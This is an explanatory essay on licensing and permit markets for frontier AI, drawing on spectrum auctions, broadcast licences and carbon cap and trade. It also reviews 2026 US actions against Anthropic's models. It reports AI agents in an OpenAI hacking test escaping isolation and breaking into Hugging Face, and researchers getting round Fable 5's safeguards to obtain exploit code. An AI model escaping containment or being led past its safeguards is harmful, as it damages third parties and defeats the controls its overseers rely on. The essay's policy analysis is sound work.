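American spectrum auctions had raised more than $230bn by 2023. The largest, in 2020–21, sold part of the C-band, a range of frequencies well suited to 5G phones, for about $81bn. Britain raised £22.5bn in 2000 from licences for 3G phones.

A high bid can also be a sign that the bidder will be unable to pay. NextWave, a new company, bid about $4.7bn for American licences in 1996, when the FCC let small firms pay in instalments, and soon went bankrupt. The FCC took the licences back and sold them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not cancel licences for non-payment during a bankruptcy. Much of the spectrum went unused for years.

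The FCC has since asked for payment up front. Winners in its latest auction had to deposit 20% within weeks and pay the rest by the end of July, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). A winner that fails to pay owes any shortfall if the licence later sells for less than its bid, plus a penalty of 20% of its bid or of the next sale price, whichever is lower.

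Congress granted the FCC the power to auction spectrum only for limited periods, and it let the power lapse in March 2023. T-Mobile had recently won 7,156 of the 7,872 licences sold in the FCC's 2.5 GHz auction, according to TelecomLead's *FCC concludes 2.5 GHz spectrum auction fetching $427 mn*. T-Mobile had paid, but the FCC decided it could no longer issue the licences, and Congress had to pass a special law that December to allow it. Congress restored the general auction power in July 2025.

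The latest auction, in June 2026, offered 200 licences left over from a 2014 sale after winning bidders defaulted or withdrew. Seven of the 17 qualified bidders won all 200 for $3.57bn after 72 rounds. Verizon paid $3.16bn, 89% of the total, for 82 licences, while T-Mobile paid $278m for 102, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. By late August the FCC had issued 199 of the licences. It must hold another C-band auction by July 2027 and make 800 megahertz available by 2034, according to an FCC (2026) announcement.

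### Wi-Fi and the bands nobody buys

Some of the most useful spectrum can be used without a licence. In 1985 the FCC opened several bands to anyone whose device met its technical rules. Few companies wanted the band around 2.4 gigahertz, because microwave ovens leak energy there, but Wi-Fi and Bluetooth later made it one of the busiest parts of the spectrum.

Scarcity matters less in these bands because transmitters are weak. A household router's signal fades within a few dozen metres, so millions of homes can use the same frequency, and Wi-Fi devices wait for a gap before transmitting. Manufacturers must still certify the devices, but users need no permission. In return, users must tolerate interference, which can be annoying in a block of flats and would be unacceptable for air traffic control.

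An auction would probably not have created Wi-Fi. Millions of people each gained a little from an open band, but each could have left the bidding to others, while a phone company would have bid for its own use. Officials therefore have to decide before any auction how much spectrum to leave open.

### Whom do spectrum licences protect?

Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC, which issues and enforces more than three million spectrum licences, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he argues that these licences came to protect the businesses that held them by keeping competitors out, and that licence holders turned the resulting economic power into political power. Broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry persuaded officials to weaken or drop many of those duties.

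His account fits broadcasters best, since they got valuable licences for free. Auction winners pay for the advantage, so more of the profit goes to the public. But an auction can't prevent concentration, as Verizon's and T-Mobile's results show. A phone company can also usually expect to renew its licence. The FCC used to limit how much spectrum one company could hold in an area, but it dropped the limit in 2003 and now examines large holdings case by case.

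Licensing also has trouble with people who operate without a license. Wheeler recalls a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. The FCC can find such stations because they have to broadcast to be of any use.

### Political pressure on broadcasters

Broadcasters must still show that they serve the public interest when they renew their licences, usually every eight years. This requirement has sometimes helped the public. In 1969 a federal appeals court overturned the renewal of a Mississippi television station's licence after viewers complained about its racist coverage and treatment of the civil rights movement.

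It also lets officials put pressure on news organisations. In 1972 President Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its television licences. People with ties to him then challenged the licences of the *Post*'s two Florida stations, but the company kept both.

A similar dispute began in 2025 between the FCC and ABC, the Disney-owned television network. In March the FCC opened an investigation into Disney's diversity policies. In September ABC briefly suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel after FCC chairman Brendan Carr criticised his remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. On 28 April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal within a month, as TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) reports. Their licences were due to expire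 between 2028 and 2031.

The FCC says it is investigating possible discrimination by Disney and that its rules let it call in licences early when an investigation requires it. Carr has said Disney gave inadequate answers to the agency's questions. ABC says it had already handed over more than 11,000 pages, and calls the review punishment for speech the government dislikes. The order came a day after President Trump and his wife publicly called for ABC to fire Kimmel, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026).

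The Reporters Committee (2026), a press freedom group, says the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than 50 years. It also says Carr has suggested that ABC's decision not to air a July speech by Trump could count against the stations. Conservative groups have asked the FCC to refuse the renewals because they consider ABC biased.

A lawyer for ABC told a federal judge that the FCC's early licence review left the company with its "head on a guillotine" (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*, 2026). In late November the court temporarily halted the review (Radio & Television Business Report, *Court Ruling Halts FCC Early License Review of ABC Stations*, 2026). A preliminary injunction doesn't settle the case, and even a final victory would not undo the months in which ABC's editors knew that the FCC was reviewing its licences.

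### What an auction cannot decide

An auction usually gives the right to use a scarce resource to whoever expects to earn the most from it. It doesn't show whether the use is safe, so the FCC has to address safety separately, by limiting transmitters' power and people's exposure to radio waves.

The record C-band sale shows what can happen when that work is incomplete. Aircraft instruments use nearby frequencies to measure height above the ground. After phone companies had paid about $81bn, the Federal Aviation Administration warned that 5G signals might confuse some of these instruments during landing. Verizon and AT&T delayed their launch until January 2022 and then kept some transmitters near airports switched off while airlines replaced or filtered vulnerable equipment. The bids reflected the spectrum's value to phone companies but not the effects on airlines and passengers, who took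 no part in the auction.

Unlike radio spectrum, AI is not naturally scarce, so anyone who wanted to sell permits for it would first have to set a limit, as governments have done with pollution.

### How cap and trade works

Under cap and trade, a government limits the total amount of an activity and issues permits that add up to the limit. Each permit covers a fixed amount, such as one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions, and firms can sell the permits they don't need. The idea applies Coase's argument to pollution.

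Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes, and the government issues 70 one-tonne permits to each. The first factory can cut emissions for $20 a tonne and the second for $80. If each cuts 30 tonnes, the total cost is $3,000. If the first cuts 60 tonnes and sells 30 permits to the second, the same reduction costs $1,200. At a price of $50 per permit, each factory is $900 better off than without the trade.

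The EU started the first large carbon market in 2005. At first national governments proposed their own caps and gave most of the permits away. Each had a reason to be generous to its own industry, and they issued too many. The price fell from about €30 in 2006 to almost nothing by the end of 2007. Some power companies charged customers for the market value of permits they had received free. The EU later set a single cap that falls each year, auctioned more of the permits and withdrew some of the surplus. The price reached about €100 in early 2023.

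Emissions covered by the EU's carbon market have fallen by about 47%, according to Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). Much of that would probably have happened anyway, because of recessions, cheaper renewable energy and other policies. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the EU's total emissions between 2008 and 2016 were about 3.8% lower than they would have been without the market. Prices were low for most of that period, so the later effect may be larger.

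### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a market in allowances for inference, the computing a model does to answer users. They want to save energy and help small companies compete, and mention safety only as a side benefit. They chose inference because they think limiting training would harm research, and because running a popular model may take as much computing as training it. They estimate that answering ChatGPT's users takes around 10^27 operations a year, close to what it takes to train one of the largest models.

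A public body would give each large company free allowances according to a formula:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the amount of power an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor lets the authority favour companies that use clean energy, for example. A company that needs less power than the benchmark has allowances left over to sell. Bornstein and Bedi prefer free allowances to an auction because they fear an auction would drive companies abroad.

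In their model, a company chooses how much computing to do by weighing better performance against cost. If each operation costs *a* to run and the allowance for it sells for *b*, the company performs

(*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

operations, where *k* describes how quickly errors fall as computing increases. Without the scheme, *b* is zero. If *k* is 1 and an allowance costs as much as running the operation, the company does about 29% less computing. If the allowance costs a tenth as much, the reduction is only about 5%.

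The proof assumes each company's allowances are fixed, but under the formula a company that computes more now can get more allowances later, so it has less reason to cut back. The total number of allowances also has no firm ceiling, so the scheme works more like an efficiency standard than a cap. A company that halves the power it needs per operation can perform twice as many operations with the same allowances.

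Leaving training out creates another problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development or customers. If allowances made serving customers more expensive, a company might move chips to training more powerful models, which could increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

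### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, focuses more directly on safety in his World Economic Forum article. He proposes that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and sell developers tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs.

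Suppose one permit normally covers 10^25 operations and costs $1m. A run of 10^27 operations would need 100 permits, or $100m. A developer with strong safeguards might have a multiplier of 0.5 and pay $50m, while a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would pay $200m. The careless developer would save money by matching the stronger safeguards if doing so cost less than $150m. Ordinary licensing gives developers no such incentive once they meet the minimum standard.

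Christoph's main argument for using compute is that it is easy to measure, since cloud companies already log and bill it. Gan also cites research showing that officials could count compute and that cloud providers could tell training from inference, but notes that it is harder to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split a run to stay below the threshold and that monitoring could become surveillance. He also concedes that "compute is not harm", which is the main weakness of the comparison with carbon.

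A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever chimney it comes from, so governments can let factories trade emission permits freely. The danger from AI may depend more on the most capable model than on total computing. A total cap of 10^28 operations would allow 100 training runs of 10^26 or a single run of 10^28. Both would need the same number of permits, but the single run would probably produce a much more capable model, and trading would let one company collect all the permits for it. A regulator could limit the size of each run or require steeply more permits per operation as runs get larger. Most of the safety benefit would then come from the limit on each run, and the market would only allocate the computing that the limit allowed.

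Timing is also a problem. Evaluators can't test a model before it is trained, so a multiplier set before training would have to depend on the developer's earlier models and its plans. AI developers could instead pay after testing, much as European companies hand over carbon permits after the year in which they emit. But by then the dangerous model would already exist, and its developer would only owe more money. As with Shavell's firm that cannot pay, this wouldn't deter a company whose mistake could cost more than it owns.

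### Who would set the cap?

Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon will cause, but nobody has a comparable estimate for compute. Christoph leaves the size of the cap to the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable limit would suit this uncertainty better than a fixed cap, but someone would still have to set it.

If each country set its own cap, it would have the same reason to be generous as European governments had in 2005. *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, describes an international agreement that includes the United States and China. Countries use cap and trade to limit the growth of computing to one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend. The dividend matters a great deal because only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37.

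Such a cap might also have to cover consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double, the plan might require permits for these chips or a redesign that prevents their use for training AI.

A permit market also needs enough buyers. The European carbon market covers thousands of power plants and factories, while only a few companies train frontier models. One of them could buy extra permits to hold back a rival, much as a phone company might hoard spectrum. Limiting each company's share would help, but it would also shrink the market and make permits harder to trade.

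Companies can still trade computing power itself. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a market that Milgrom's firm, Auctionomics, is working on, in which customers bid for time on chips. It would use package bids, since a customer may need many chips for an uninterrupted period. Such a market would help companies find the cheapest chips, but it would not limit how much computing they do or require anyone's permission.

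Selling permits would also give governments a financial interest in AI, and the public would gain a share of the profits, as it does from spectrum. A tax on compute could do the same, and in the theoretical model of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), such a tax reduces income inequality if the government pays out the proceeds as a basic income. But governments can come to depend on this money. Up to $3.3bn from the June 2026 spectrum auction was already committed to repaying government borrowing, partly for replacing equipment in phone networks. A government that relied on AI permits in the same way would lose money if it stopped selling them, even if stopping were safest.

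## What would a licence for frontier AI cover?

Under most proposals to license frontier AI, a company would get permission by showing that it met safety conditions, as in drug approval, rather than by buying a permit. The proposals differ mainly in what needs permission, which could be a model's release, the training run that produces the model, the data centre where training takes place, or the company itself.

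### Licensing the release

In the simplest design, a developer may train any model but needs a licence to release it widely. Anderljung and colleagues would tie this licence to a set of safety standards. The developer would assess the model's dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and keep looking for new dangers after release. Depending on the risk, the standards might allow a full release, a release with extra safeguards, or no release. A developer that stopped meeting the standards would lose its licence. In 2023 the group thought licensing might be excessive for the models of the time and took no view on which agency should be in charge.

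Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would control the release of AI models. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that it would cover models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme, and any that released a model without clearance would owe $1m for every day it stayed in use. That comes to $365m a year, which a company expecting billions from a new model could treat as a cost of doing business.

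The main proposals treat publishing a model's weights as one kind of release, with no separate licence, although it calls for harder tests. *Certified Safe* would have developers test a model using the methods available to its future users. People who download the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the developer would have to try this too. The same model might therefore qualify for release as a chatbot but not as a download. In 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, asked Congress for rules to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability.

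### Licensing the training run

A licence required only for release would not prevent the theft of a model before then. Anderljung and colleagues give two more reasons to license development as well. Developers use models internally before release, and they may never release some of them, using them instead to make other products. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it can protect its models from theft, keeps a register of incidents, and assesses the risks before each new training run. There are precedents for control before release. American law requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins must register, vet their staff and admit inspectors.

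*Certified Safe* sets out the most detailed procedure. It imagines a Federal AI Administration in the US Department of Energy, which would supervise a model from the first plans until after its release:

1. The developer reports how many operations it plans to use. Normally only runs above 10^26 go further, but the agency can include a smaller one if its design is unusual.
2. The developer applies for permission to train. It submits the model's design, a timetable, its safety measures, evidence that its data centres are secure, and forecasts of what the model will be able to do at set points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this.
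3. During training, the developer tests the unfinished model at those points and compares the results with its forecasts. Meanwhile it agrees with the agency on the requirements for release and on the tests that will show whether the model meets them.
4. After training, the developer runs the tests. Officials watch some of them and repeat a sample, preferably without saying in advance which ones. They have full access to the model.
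5. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a card listing the conditions under which the developer may deploy it. Any other deployment is illegal.

The forecasts are the main difference from aircraft certification. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will solve 20–30% of a set of hard biology problems halfway through training, but the model solves 60%. The developer must revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts include much more dangerous abilities, it must improve security, and the board can halt the run. A developer that underestimates its model's abilities therefore risks a pause, while one that overestimates them has to pay for security it doesn't need. The weakness is that some abilities appear suddenly, and *Certified Safe* accepts that existing prediction methods may miss them.

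The agency can refuse permission to train if it cannot verify the developer's forecasts or security. If a model fails a requirement after training, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or apply for a narrower use. After release, the agency can inspect the company, fine it, and suspend or withdraw the licence.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, would license training runs of 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require applicants to present detailed plans for reducing risks, including how they would shut a system down. Some systems would be illegal whatever the plan, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, can escape the environment they run in, or improve other AI systems. The regulator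 could revoke the licences of a developer that broke these rules, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

The ban on AI that improves AI would affect the whole industry. Frontier developers are already trying to automate much of their own research, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. For the most advanced models, ControlAI's scheme is closer to a prohibition than a licence.

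### Licensing data centres and chips

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at RAND, considers a licence for each of three stages of AI development. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, could need a licence for its data centres. OpenAI could need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, a single licence could cover all three stages, or a licence for release could depend on how safely the developer had trained the model.

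In each case, Smith would ask for strong security, regular tests during and after training, and monitoring of what people do with the released model. A developer would get a licence to release a model only by showing that it behaves safely and by fixing any problems the tests reveal. He considers three possible regulators:

- the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls on chips and was taking on the testing of AI models;
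- the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers, technical staff in its national laboratories, and experience with nuclear secrets;
- a new agency devoted to AI.

He argues that the ability to react quickly may be a regulator's most important quality. The EPA's record of missed deadlines on new chemicals suggests that this would be hard to achieve.

ControlAI proposes licensing any data centre that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. The operator would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. About 100 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach this limit. At 35% use, a site of that size would need about nine years to perform the 10^25 operations that would require a training licence. A low limit makes it harder to hide a large training run by spreading it over many small sites, but it would also cover many universities and companies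 that are far from the frontier.

*Certified Safe* would instead grade data centres by the attackers they could keep out. A site that could stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service would be allowed to train only the less sensitive models.

### Licensing the developer

In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a broader scheme than their 2025 bill. The framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent body if they develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, controlling the quality and use of data, and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict rules on conflicts of interest. The framework was only an outline and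 didn't say when the body should refuse a licence. It also called for letting people sue AI companies for harm, combining licensing with liability as Shavell's analysis recommends.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should focus on large developers, not on particular models. They suggest, as an example, covering any company that spends more than $1bn a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does. Rules for the company could cover dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as a dishonest employee or the theft of a valuable algorithm.

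They don't endorse any particular duties for such a company. The possibilities range from publishing information about risks to site licences and constant inspection, as in nuclear power. They also accept that their approach would miss dangerous models from smaller companies if the technology became cheap. Companies might try to avoid the limit by splitting their spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law.

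In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules that would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | What needs permission | Which cases it covers | Who decides | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide release, and possibly development | Models that could be very dangerous; training compute as a first guide | Left open | Failure to meet safety standards |
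| 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office | The company's work on advanced or high-risk models | Defined by the type of model | A new independent body | Not spelled out |
| Smith | The data centre, training and release, together or separately | No fixed threshold | Commerce, Energy or a new agency | Weak security, missing tests or unsolved safety problems |
| *Certified Safe* | Training and release | More than 10^26 operations | A new agency, for example within Energy | Forecasts it cannot verify, weak security or a failed requirement |
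| ControlAI | Training, large data centres, and applications of licensed models | 10^25 operations for training; 10^17 a second for data centres | An independent national regulator | Failure to meet safety requirements, or a banned capability |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | The company, if lawmakers choose licensing | For example, $1bn a year of spending on AI research | Left open | Left open |

### How a compute threshold works

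The 10^26 figure comes from an order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers only to report training runs above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number still appeared in later bills.

To calculate training compute, multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run actually uses, and the length of the run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the run uses 35% of their capacity:

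- operations per second: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19
- time to reach 10^26: 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) = about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days

The same chips would reach ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 in a little over three days. A developer with only 10,000 of them would need about 11 months to reach 10^26.

A developer can do this calculation before training to find out whether it needs a licence. Officials can check the answer against the number of chips and the money spent, which are hard to hide at this scale. A rule that applied only to dangerous models would lack both advantages, because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until somebody has trained and tested it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a rule would give companies a reason not to look for dangers.

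### What a threshold misses

The threshold of 10^26 operations was a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4, and there is no evidence that a model becomes dangerous at that point. Progress since then has weakened the link between training compute and ability.

A licensing threshold based on training compute may miss some capable systems. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. Its smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many larger models at these tasks, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models do better when they have more time to work on a problem, but the threshold doesn't count this computing because it takes place after training. Several hundred small models working together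 might also be more dangerous than one large model, even if each small model is exempt.

Better methods also let developers get more capability from smaller models. *Certified Safe* notes that Mistral-7B, a model from late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times its size.

It can also be unclear which computing to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the run that produces its final model, after using 3 × 10^25 on a failed attempt. The developer needs a licence only if the failed attempt counts, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Similar questions arise over the computing used to generate artificial training data, and over models that keep learning after release. Companies near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the answer that keeps them below it.

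A fixed compute threshold can become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more companies pass it with models that are no longer near the frontier. A Californian bill, SB 1047, was meant to avoid this by covering only models that also cost at least $100m to train, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

These objections are serious if the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, but less so if it only decides which models an official should look at first. The agency in *Certified Safe* could add unusual smaller models and would need a way to update the threshold. That discretion would make the rule harder to evade, but it would also make it harder for companies to know in advance whether they needed a licence.

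### When must a developer ask?

If developers must get a licence before training a model, the authority can prevent a dangerous one from being built, but it has to decide based on plans and forecasts. If they need a licence only before release, the authority can test the model itself, but somebody may already have stolen it or used it inside the company.

Refusing a licence late is also expensive. Justice Douglas raised this objection over the Fermi 1 reactor, and AI developers now have far more money at stake. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518bn to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it.

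An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can cause harm before its developer asks to release it. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in a setting that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers.

A licence needed only for release would not have covered this test. A development licence could have, but only if its conditions dealt with isolation and someone outside OpenAI had checked that the isolation worked. Licensing would also require developers to run more tests of dangerous abilities, so the regulator would have to supervise the testing as well as read the results.

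The breach is better evidence that AI development should be controlled than that licensing is the way to control it. The victim could identify who had attacked it, and OpenAI can pay for this amount of damage, so liability and a compulsory standard for isolating tests might be enough for similar cases. The case for a licence depends more on harm that no company could pay for.

In a September 2026 post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that older company frameworks had focused mainly on releasing finished models. OpenAI now writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to increase a model's abilities significantly. These resemble the application for permission to train in *Certified Safe*, except that OpenAI itself decides whether they are good enough.

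Permission also has to cover changes after release, because developers update their models frequently. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer would tell the agency about changes meant to fix a safety problem, and could usually keep the model in use while repeating some of the tests. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that don't significantly increase a model's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it is often unclear when an updated model becomes a new one. They suggest that companies report regularly on all their models, and whenever they make a major decision that could add substantial risk. This would avoid arguments over definitions, but it would require companies to report those decisions, not to get permission for them.

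### Who has asked for a licence?

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. In written answers afterwards, he also supported risk assessments before release, as *Certified Safe* notes. Microsoft also proposed licences in May 2023, for powerful models and the data centres that run them.

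Altman sounded very different in May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him how much it would harm America's chances of winning the AI race to follow the EU in creating a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded and concerned a broader system than the one he had proposed in 2023, so his answer didn't strictly contradict his earlier position.

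Altman's position in June 2026 was harder to reconcile with it. He urged lawmakers to reject compulsory approval before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would include independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a gate would amount to a licence if a public authority decided which models could pass, but would be closer to compulsory certification if a private evaluator decided.

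OpenAI also backed a bill that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In his September post, Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said companies should not wait for them. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", although he had based his answer to Cruz on competition. He stressed that slowing down when necessary did not mean stopping. He did not repeat his 2023 call for a licensing agency.

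*Certified Safe* lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the supporters of approval regulation. In July 2023 he told the Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, which is close to licensing even though he proposed it as a testing and auditing regime. His essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower progress but not for a licence. According to NDTV Profit, it sets out three steps:

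- every frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety work;
- developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where they need it;
- countries coordinate globally.

Anthropic's draft bill is further from licensing than Amodei's 2023 testimony was. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only a federal judge could halt a model, and only if the Commerce Department requested it and a catastrophe were imminent. A developer could therefore release a model by default, and the government would have to prove the danger.

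The clearest call for licensing in October 2026 came from outside the industry. The article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, asked Congress to require a federal licence before any frontier developer could sell shares to the public. Developers already on the stock market, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, would need a licence for their frontier work too. A licence would require:

- independent evaluation before deployment;
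- an enforceable power to pause training or deployment, which no computing contract could override;
- insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm the company could plausibly cause.

The article's argument is similar to Shavell's. It says that the law protects shareholders from losing more than they invested because it assumes companies can compensate the people they harm, which no company could do after a catastrophe. The article is less persuasive when it says that licensing did not destroy the nuclear industry, because American regulators permitted no new reactors for decades, though licensing was only one cause of the halt.

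Tying the licence to a share sale would give the government leverage when a company badly wants to sell shares. But a company could avoid the rule by staying private, unless Congress also licensed its models or its training runs. By late November 2026 Congress had not passed any of the bills that would require audits or evaluations before deployment, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview of American rules for frontier AI.

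## Is frontier AI already licensed in practice?

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. Yet in June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models three days after releasing them. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back the general release of its next model at officials' request. Critics say the United States now has de facto licensing, but the administration calls the arrangement voluntary. The European Union and China both have written rules, and China's are much closer to a licence.

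### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration had resisted rules that might slow AI down, but the prospect of automated hacking changed its view. The administration considered asking developers for 90 days' access to new models before settling on 30, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

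The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, which appears as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
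- work with the government to choose those partners, so that banks, hospitals and similar organisations can strengthen their defences first.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer therefore can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, as it could with a compute threshold. The order apparently wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

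The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that other laws already give government departments.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing". It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

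### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

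Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter referred to a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but the letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

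Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but four members of the House, two from each party, raised the same issue in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to these models and whether the department had tested others against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, what would get the requirement lifted, and who would decide. A published licensing law would normally answer most of these questions before anyone applied.

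The department lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). These terms resemble the conditions of a licence, though the licence requirement no longer applied.

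Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By the company's count, the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argues that if officials recalled every model with a narrow flaw like the one at issue, no developer could release a new model.

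### A delayed release, an unpublished framework and an accord

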